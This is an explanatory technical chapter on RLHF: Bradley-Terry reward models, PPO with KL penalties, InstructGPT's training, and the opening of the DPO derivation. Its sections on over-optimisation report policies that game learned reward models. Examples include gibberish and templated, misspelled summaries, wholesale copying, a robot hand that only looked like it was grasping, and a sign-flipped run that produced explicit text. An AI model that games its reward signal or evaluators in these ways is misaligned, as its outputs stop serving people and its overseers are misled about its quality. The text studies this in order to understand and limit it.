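Comparing also takes less skill than demonstrating. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, note that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. A person could not demonstrate some tasks, such as a backflip by a one-legged simulated robot.

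A comparison shows which response is better but not by how much. PPO also needs the size of the difference, which has to come from a statistical model.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

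$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. A reward gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that $y_w$ is preferred, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way on a different scale, where a gap of 1 is about 174 rating points.

To get scores from comparisons, we find the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If people choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 1. A single choice doesn't show how much better the chosen answer is, so we infer that from how often people disagree. A pair that splits people evenly gets similar scores, while a pair with a near-unanimous winner gets scores far apart. When each pair has only one label, the network estimates the gap from similar pairs.

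Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the predictions, since 103 and 102 predict the same choices as 3 and 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a response that scores 5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. This is harmless for the policy gradient, where an amount that depends only on the prompt acts like a baseline. Developers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. Multiplying the scores does change the predictions, and doubling them turns a 73% prediction into 88%.

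The model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that people almost never err when two scores are far apart. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability of choosing the higher-scoring response below 95%, however large the gap.

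Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, question whether the Bradley-Terry model is necessary. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which an ordinary classifier can learn to do. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several responses, but it may not be enough for PPO, which maximises average reward. Suppose one policy's responses score 0 or 10 with equal probability and another's always score 6. The second policy has the higher average, but if the 10 were raised to 20, the first would, even though the responses would still be ranked in the same order.

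### Learning from short clips

The method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017 runs three processes at once. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person, who marks one clip as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The software discards any pair the person declines to compare. The third process fits the reward predictor to all the comparisons collected so far, and the policy then trains on the updated predictor.

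The predictor gives a reward to each moment of behaviour, and a clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is the sum of these rewards. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks (usually three) and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. This selection was meant to make each question more informative, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

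People judged under 1% of the agent's behaviour and took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. But each human-feedback result on these tasks comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks.

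A program that compared clips by their true reward provided a second set of labels. With 1,400 of these labels, the method did slightly better on the robotics tasks than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to train on because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent learned a good deal on most, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips can be hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro it beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. The method also worked for behaviour that had no reward function. People made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the one-legged robot learned from them to do repeated backflips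 and land upright.

The researchers also tried collecting all the labels at the start. Performance was poor, and in Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Human error did not cause this, because the labels in this test came from the program with access to the true score. The predictor had been trained only on early behaviour and had captured only part of the true reward, and there were no new labels to correct it once the policy changed.

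### Building a reward model from a language model

For text, the reward predictor is itself a language model. Stiennon and colleagues started with a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries and added a linear layer with random initial weights. The model turns the prompt and the whole response into a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, for example), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them, which is the score.

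The model trains on preference pairs, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the human's choice, averaged over the dataset. If the reward model scores the chosen summary 1 point above the rejected one, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen summary 1 point below, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the predicted probability, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks incorrectly therefore influence training more than pairs it ranks correctly.

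Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. They gave the labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, after earlier work at OpenAI had produced summaries that labellers liked but researchers did not. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so no reward model could have come near 100%. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

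People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO on this reward to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for them by about 5 percentage points, but the rate for a larger trained policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, was still about 65%.

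The reward model was sensitive to meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But when a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the new version higher only 63% of the time, while other people preferred it 76% of the time. About 40% of the time, it also gave a higher score to a post's title written twice than to the title written once.

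### Over-optimisation

Errors like these may be rare in the reward model's training data, but the policy is trained to produce whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. Because the reward is a proxy for human judgement, raising it far enough can produce responses that people would judge to be worse. This is over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

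Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while the labellers' actual preference fell, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

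One post was about a landlord who had left a fridge broken for a month. The over-optimised policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a colleague and a roommate's rent followed almost the same template, including the misspellings, though the summaries still conveyed the rough gist. Optimising ROUGE instead of the learned reward made summary quality peak sooner and at a much lower level.

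Measuring this in detail with human labels would have been expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard in place of humans. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

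They optimised with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both, they measured how far the outputs had moved as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so taking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 5.9 nats.

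The gold score rose and then fell, following a different curve for each method. Setting the slope of each fitted curve to zero gives the position and height of its peak.

| Method | Gold score at distance $d$ | Peak at | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d=\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ |
| PPO | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |

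Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast real quality improves at first and $\beta$ is how fast the proxy degrades. If the curves held at every distance, best-of-$n$ would lose its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and PPO at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed that it extrapolated to $n=60{,}000$. The PPO curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small distances.

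Larger reward models did better. With PPO, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as size increased, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater distance. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same distance and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

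PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to safe limits for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Over-optimisation can also occur without PPO or a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in DPO.

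Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality, rather than a mere levelling off, mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Simple noise in the proxy score would not cause a fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, but it still raises the gold score. If the two have equal variance, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy score.

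Because the gold model stands in for human labellers, the experiment leaves out the error that arises when labellers' choices differ from what they actually want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand from the 2017 work that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Even a perfect model of the labellers' choices would have rewarded this behaviour.

### More data, fresh labels and better judges

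Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

In a simple model, the responses' true scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $N$ draws is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. A KL budget of $K$ allows roughly the same selection as taking the best of $e^K$ responses, which is about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the average. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing is known about the others, so the data cannot support a choice better than the best of $2M$. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, the comparisons cannot guide further optimisation.

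Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ did nearly as well, at 99.0%, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. Returns diminish steeply under either rule. If the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling it means raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. These tests selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model, so they do not show that the rule holds when PPO changes the policy.

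More labels can be collected during training rather than at the start, as the Pong experiment suggests. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process. In each round, the latest policy generated new responses, a gold model labelled them, and a new reward model was trained on the labels before PPO ran again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest data. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was also safer, because policies continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the number of useful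 rounds may differ for larger ones.

A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed set of pairs may not train a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges that give their verdicts as text, for training on creative writing. At every size, judges that reasoned in writing first were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. But when the judges chose between fresh responses from a policy in training, the ones that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, measured by each policy's peak rating from a gold model.

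In one case, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The policy that learned from the trained judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501, below the 542 that the policy using the untrained judge had at the same point. Stopping the judge's training early sometimes gave a better reward than finishing it. Making the judge larger generally helped, even when it was already bigger than the policy.

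The result about reasoning is less certain than the one about accuracy. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, and their gold model also answers immediately, so it may share quirks with the judges it favoured. A smaller check with a different gold model was inconclusive.

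## How does PPO train a language model on human preferences, and what does it cost?

A reward model can score any response, so PPO can maximise that score much as it would a game score. Developers combine the score with a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation.

### The penalty inside the reward

Ziegler and colleagues built the penalty into the reward itself. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, PPO maximises

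$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Averaged over the policy's own responses, $R$ gives the KL-regularised objective from the first section.

Suppose a response scores 1.2, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the log-ratio is 10 nats. The penalty is 0.5, so the reward is 0.7. A response that scores 0.8 and is equally likely under the policy and the reference model has no penalty, so its reward is higher. The log-ratio of 10 means that the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to produce the first response. If that response is 50 tokens long, the log-ratio averages 0.2 nats per token, which makes each token only about 22% more likely on average.

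The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, for each extra point of reward. PPO doesn't reach this optimum in a normal run. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best reward possible at each KL divergence, and PPO was still well short of it after two million responses. Longer training closed most of the gap. How far the policy drifts therefore depends on when training stops as well as on $\beta$.

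Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the penalty divides exactly among them. Each token gets its own penalty, and the last one also gets the reward model's score:

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a guide to the code behind the 2019 work. In the guide's example, the prompt is "usually", the response is ", he would", and the reward model's score is 0.4. The table uses a $\beta$ of 0.15, the starting value in that code.

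| Token | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.32 | −3.65 | −0.33 | 0.050 |
| he | −5.00 | −5.04 | −0.04 | 0.006 |
| would | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.64 | −0.095 + 0.4 = 0.305 |

(The guide's text mistakenly adds the penalty instead of subtracting it.) The policy has become less likely than the reference to write the first two tokens, so they earn small bonuses. The rewards add up to 0.361, the same as subtracting the whole penalty at the end, but the credit each token gets is different. As Lambert explains, PPO subtracts each token's penalty before it computes the advantages, so the penalty for an unusual token mainly lowers the advantages of that token and those leading up to it. The critic learns to predict the reward after penalties.

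A given $\beta$ means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward models so that the original model's responses had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. Even then, runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end up at quite different divergences. For some tasks they instead chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each batch:

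$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}-D_{\mathrm{target}}}{D_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

If the target is 10 nats and the divergence is 12 or more, $\beta$ rises by 2%.

### What the 2019 experiments found

Ziegler and colleagues first trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Labellers picked the best of four continuations about 5,000 times for each style. After training, they preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text.

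To see what the KL penalty contributed, the researchers removed it from a version of the positive-text task in which an automatic classifier supplied the reward. The policy continued three unrelated excerpts with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier scored the policy's output at +8.0 on average, equivalent to 99.97% confidence that the text was positive. The policy still produced gibberish when the researchers added an entropy bonus. The labellers' instructions for these tasks covered only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

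They also trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels for each. In one arrangement, labellers kept judging summaries from the latest policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. In the other, labellers judged only the original model's summaries, before PPO began. Labellers preferred the policy trained with continuing labels 71% of the time on Reddit posts according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table, which also gives 65% for news articles. On the style tasks, the two arrangements did equally well.

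Fresh labels probably helped with summaries, as they did in the earlier Pong experiment, but by how much is uncertain. On Reddit posts in the same set of comparisons, the policy trained with 30,000 labels beat the one trained with 60,000 labels 60% of the time. More labels are unlikely to have done harm, and the researchers attributed the result to noise.

A bigger problem with the summaries was that the policy copied whole sentences from the source. These made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model on each.

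Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. They had not caught this during training, partly because continuous labelling made quality control harder. Continuous labelling also complicated the software, since a bug in labelling, reward modelling or PPO could stop the whole process. They recommended collecting labels in batches and keeping the reward model fixed during each round of PPO.

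### How InstructGPT was trained

Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT by applying the method to GPT-3 and to a much wider range of tasks, mostly requests that customers had submitted through OpenAI's web interface. They hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and compare responses.

Training began with 16 passes of SFT over demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting unseen demonstrations, a sign of overfitting, but further passes still improved its reward model scores and human ratings.

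For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs and is much quicker than comparing each pair separately. But when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each response could be used in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update prevented the overfitting and saved computation, because the reward model had to process each response only once.

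PPO then used about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. The policy generated 256,000 responses, about eight per prompt, in 500 batches of 512. PPO went through each batch once, in eight minibatches, so each response contributed to one gradient step, whereas in the robotics experiments described earlier, PPO made ten passes over its data. The KL coefficient was 0.02 and the clipping limit was the usual 0.2.

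Policies of all three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters) used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the critic started as a copy of it. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could fit the comparisons better, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a critic. It would also have made PPO require much more compute.

Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model makes sense because both read text and output a number. But the reward model learns to score only finished responses, while the critic has to predict the final reward from unfinished ones. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models, shows what a reward model outputs partway through a response. In one example, the scores were between about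 −7 and −4 for most of the response, then rose to 0.65 at the final token, which is the only meaningful score. A critic copied from this reward model therefore starts with poor predictions for partial responses, and PPO has to correct them. Huang and colleagues still used this starting point, citing earlier evidence that it improves the first updates to the policy.

### What labellers preferred

Labellers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

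These figures measure the whole pipeline, including the demonstrations. A comparison with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model better shows what PPO and the reward model added. InstructGPT beat that model about 73% of the time, a large gain over imitation alone.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its responses on tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt contained everything it needed, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no less toxic, and when told to be toxic it was much more so than GPT-3. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so following a harmful request could earn a high reward.

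The quality of the policy is limited by the human judgements used to train the reward model. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular contractors, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted the choices of contractors in their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. A separate set of labellers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors. But they came from the same vendors, so this is weak evidence about what people in general would prefer.

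Some of the contractors' habits carried over into the model. For example, InstructGPT was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Its answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately, followed by a list of factors such as the cannonball's weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the model hedges this way because they instructed labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

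### Lost skills and the pretraining mix

PPO made GPT-3 worse at several tasks that the contractors' comparisons did not cover. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' results on reading comprehension (SQuAD v2 and DROP), French-to-English translation, and common sense (HellaSwag). Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tasks. "Examples" means that the prompt contained worked examples of the task.

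| Task | Examples | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuAD v2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Translation | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Translation | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
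| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". Their remedy was to keep training on some of GPT-3's original text during PPO, by adding a term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining data}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a weight, set to 27.8, and is unrelated to the discount in the earlier sections. For every PPO response, the model also trained on eight pieces of pretraining text. The version of InstructGPT in the preference results above includes this mix, which made little difference to labellers' preferences.

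The mix recovered most of the losses when prompts contained examples, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It helped much less on DROP without examples, but most of that loss came before PPO, since the SFT model had already lost almost as much.

Strengthening the KL penalty without adding data did not fully restore the 1.3-billion-parameter model's performance on DROP and SQuAD, even with $\beta$ raised as far as 2.0, 100 times the usual value. The reward fell sharply, and using the original GPT-3 as the reference model did not bring a full recovery either. The stronger penalty probably failed to restore performance because it compares the two models only on the policy's responses to the training prompts. If few of those prompts ask for a French translation, the penalty does little to stop the model's French from getting worse.

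### Four networks and a generation loop

During RLHF, PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. SFT needs only the policy. Clipping also requires the probabilities from the policy that generated the batch, but the software stores them during sampling, so PPO doesn't need a fifth network.

The policy and critic, which PPO trains, take far more memory than the reference and reward models, which stay frozen. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, a network in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. A frozen network needs only the two bytes for the weight. If all four networks have 7 billion parameters, the policy and critic take 112 gigabytes each and the other two take 14 each. The total is 252 gigabytes, compared with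 112 for SFT, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation. Huang and colleagues trained policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters on eight H100 processors, and for the largest they had to move the reference and reward models into the computer's ordinary memory.

Sharing networks can reduce the total. In the 2019 code, the critic was an extra output layer on the policy. Ziegler and colleagues also tried and failed several times to merge the policy and the reward model, which might have made the reward model harder to exploit. They had at most 60,000 labelled examples for the reward model and two million responses for the policy. To stay good at both tasks, a shared network had to train on the labelled examples so many times that it overfitted.

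Ouyang and colleagues report that training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation for SFT and 60 for PPO with the pretraining mix. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.) PPO therefore used about 12 times as much computation as SFT, but less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to pretrain GPT-3.

Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to the pretraining mix. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The mix used about two million pieces of text, and if each filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, training on them took around 50 petaflop/s-days. On the same assumption, generating the 256,000 responses, running the reference model on them and training the policy would take about 10, and the two add up to the reported total. On this estimate, PPO alone needed about twice as many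 operations as SFT, and the pretraining mix, which repaired the damage to other skills, needed several times more than PPO.

PPO takes longer than a count of its operations would suggest, however, because the policy has to write its responses one token at a time, which often leaves processors idle. SFT can process all the tokens of a demonstration at once. When Hugging Face tried to reproduce the 2019 summarisation results with PPO, its processors ran at only about 30% of capacity. One run, for a model with fewer than a billion parameters, took almost four days on a machine that rented for $31 an hour, for a total of nearly $3,000.

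PPO also has many settings, and successful projects have chosen quite different ones.

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in total | 2 million | 256,000 | 1 million |
| Responses per batch | 512 or 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| KL coefficient | 0.03 or 0.1 for summaries, adaptive for style | 0.02 | 0.05 |
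| Critic's starting point | Output layer set to zero | Reward model | Reward model |

PPO also requires choosing the learning rates, the clipping limits for the policy and critic, the weight on the critic's loss, $\lambda$ for the advantages, and the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. These settings don't always need extensive tuning. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for SFT, the reward model and PPO at every model size. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The policy's summaries were longer than the SFT model's, but PPO still did better when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

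### What breaks in practice

Many failures in language model PPO come from details that look harmless, such as dropout. Dropout makes the same model assign different probabilities to the same text each time, so PPO's ratios differ from 1 even before the first update, and the KL penalty becomes noisy. Huang and colleagues turn it off in all three stages.

The token that marks the end of a response can also cause problems. Training software pads short responses with a filler token so that every row in a batch has the same length, and it excludes the filler from the loss. Many programs use the end token as the filler, so they exclude the real end token too. The model then never learns to stop, and PPO starts from a policy that keeps generating text until it reaches the length limit.

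A response without an end token also has no valid score, because the reward model was trained to score responses at that token. Huang and colleagues, following the earlier OpenAI work, give every such response a fixed reward of −1. This replaces the invalid score and encourages the policy to finish within the length limit.

Even changing software libraries can alter training. The Adam optimizer divides each step by a measure of recent gradient sizes plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries apply this constant differently. With typical settings, it is effectively about 30 times smaller in PyTorch at the first step, which makes early updates larger. Hugging Face ran both versions for two passes on the same recorded responses and rewards. With PyTorch's Adam, the largest probability ratio was 1.81, compared with 1.23 for TensorFlow's, and PPO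 clipped more than four times as many ratios. The smallest GPT-2 model performed about equally well with either version, but the largest had sharp spikes in KL divergence with PyTorch's.

During Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, because it would also have turned the KL penalty into a bonus for drifting from the original model. But the same change also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed fluent while training pushed it toward the lowest possible scores. The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. They were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

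A run can also fail without a bug. Huang and colleagues trained four 1-billion-parameter policies that differed only in their random seeds, and two of them drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. These policies had learned to run words together without spaces, in strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

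The KL penalty was active throughout. At a coefficient of 0.05, a divergence of 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points of reward, but the reward model overrated these summaries by enough to outweigh that, and both runs ended with a higher total reward than the successful ones. The reward model was also the weakest of the three sizes, predicting human choices correctly only 63% of the time. PPO's objective did not show that these runs had failed, so detecting the failure required a separate judge.

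## How does DPO do without a reward model and reinforcement learning?

A formula exists for the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence, but nobody can use it directly because it contains a sum over every possible response. PPO searches for that policy instead. DPO rearranges the formula to give the reward for which a given policy is best, and fits that reward to human comparisons.

### From the objective to the best policy

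For a single prompt $x$, the KL-regularised objective is an average over the policy's responses:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into something to minimise and doesn't change which policy is best. The reward term becomes $r/\beta$, which is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, so we can move it inside the fraction:

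$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. But the denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing each value by their total, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

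The quantity to minimise is now

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy, so training can change only the divergence. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and the original objective's maximum is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

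All of this was known before 2023, and Rafailov and colleagues credit the solution to earlier papers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
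|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.731 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.161 | −0.62 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.108 | −0.62 |

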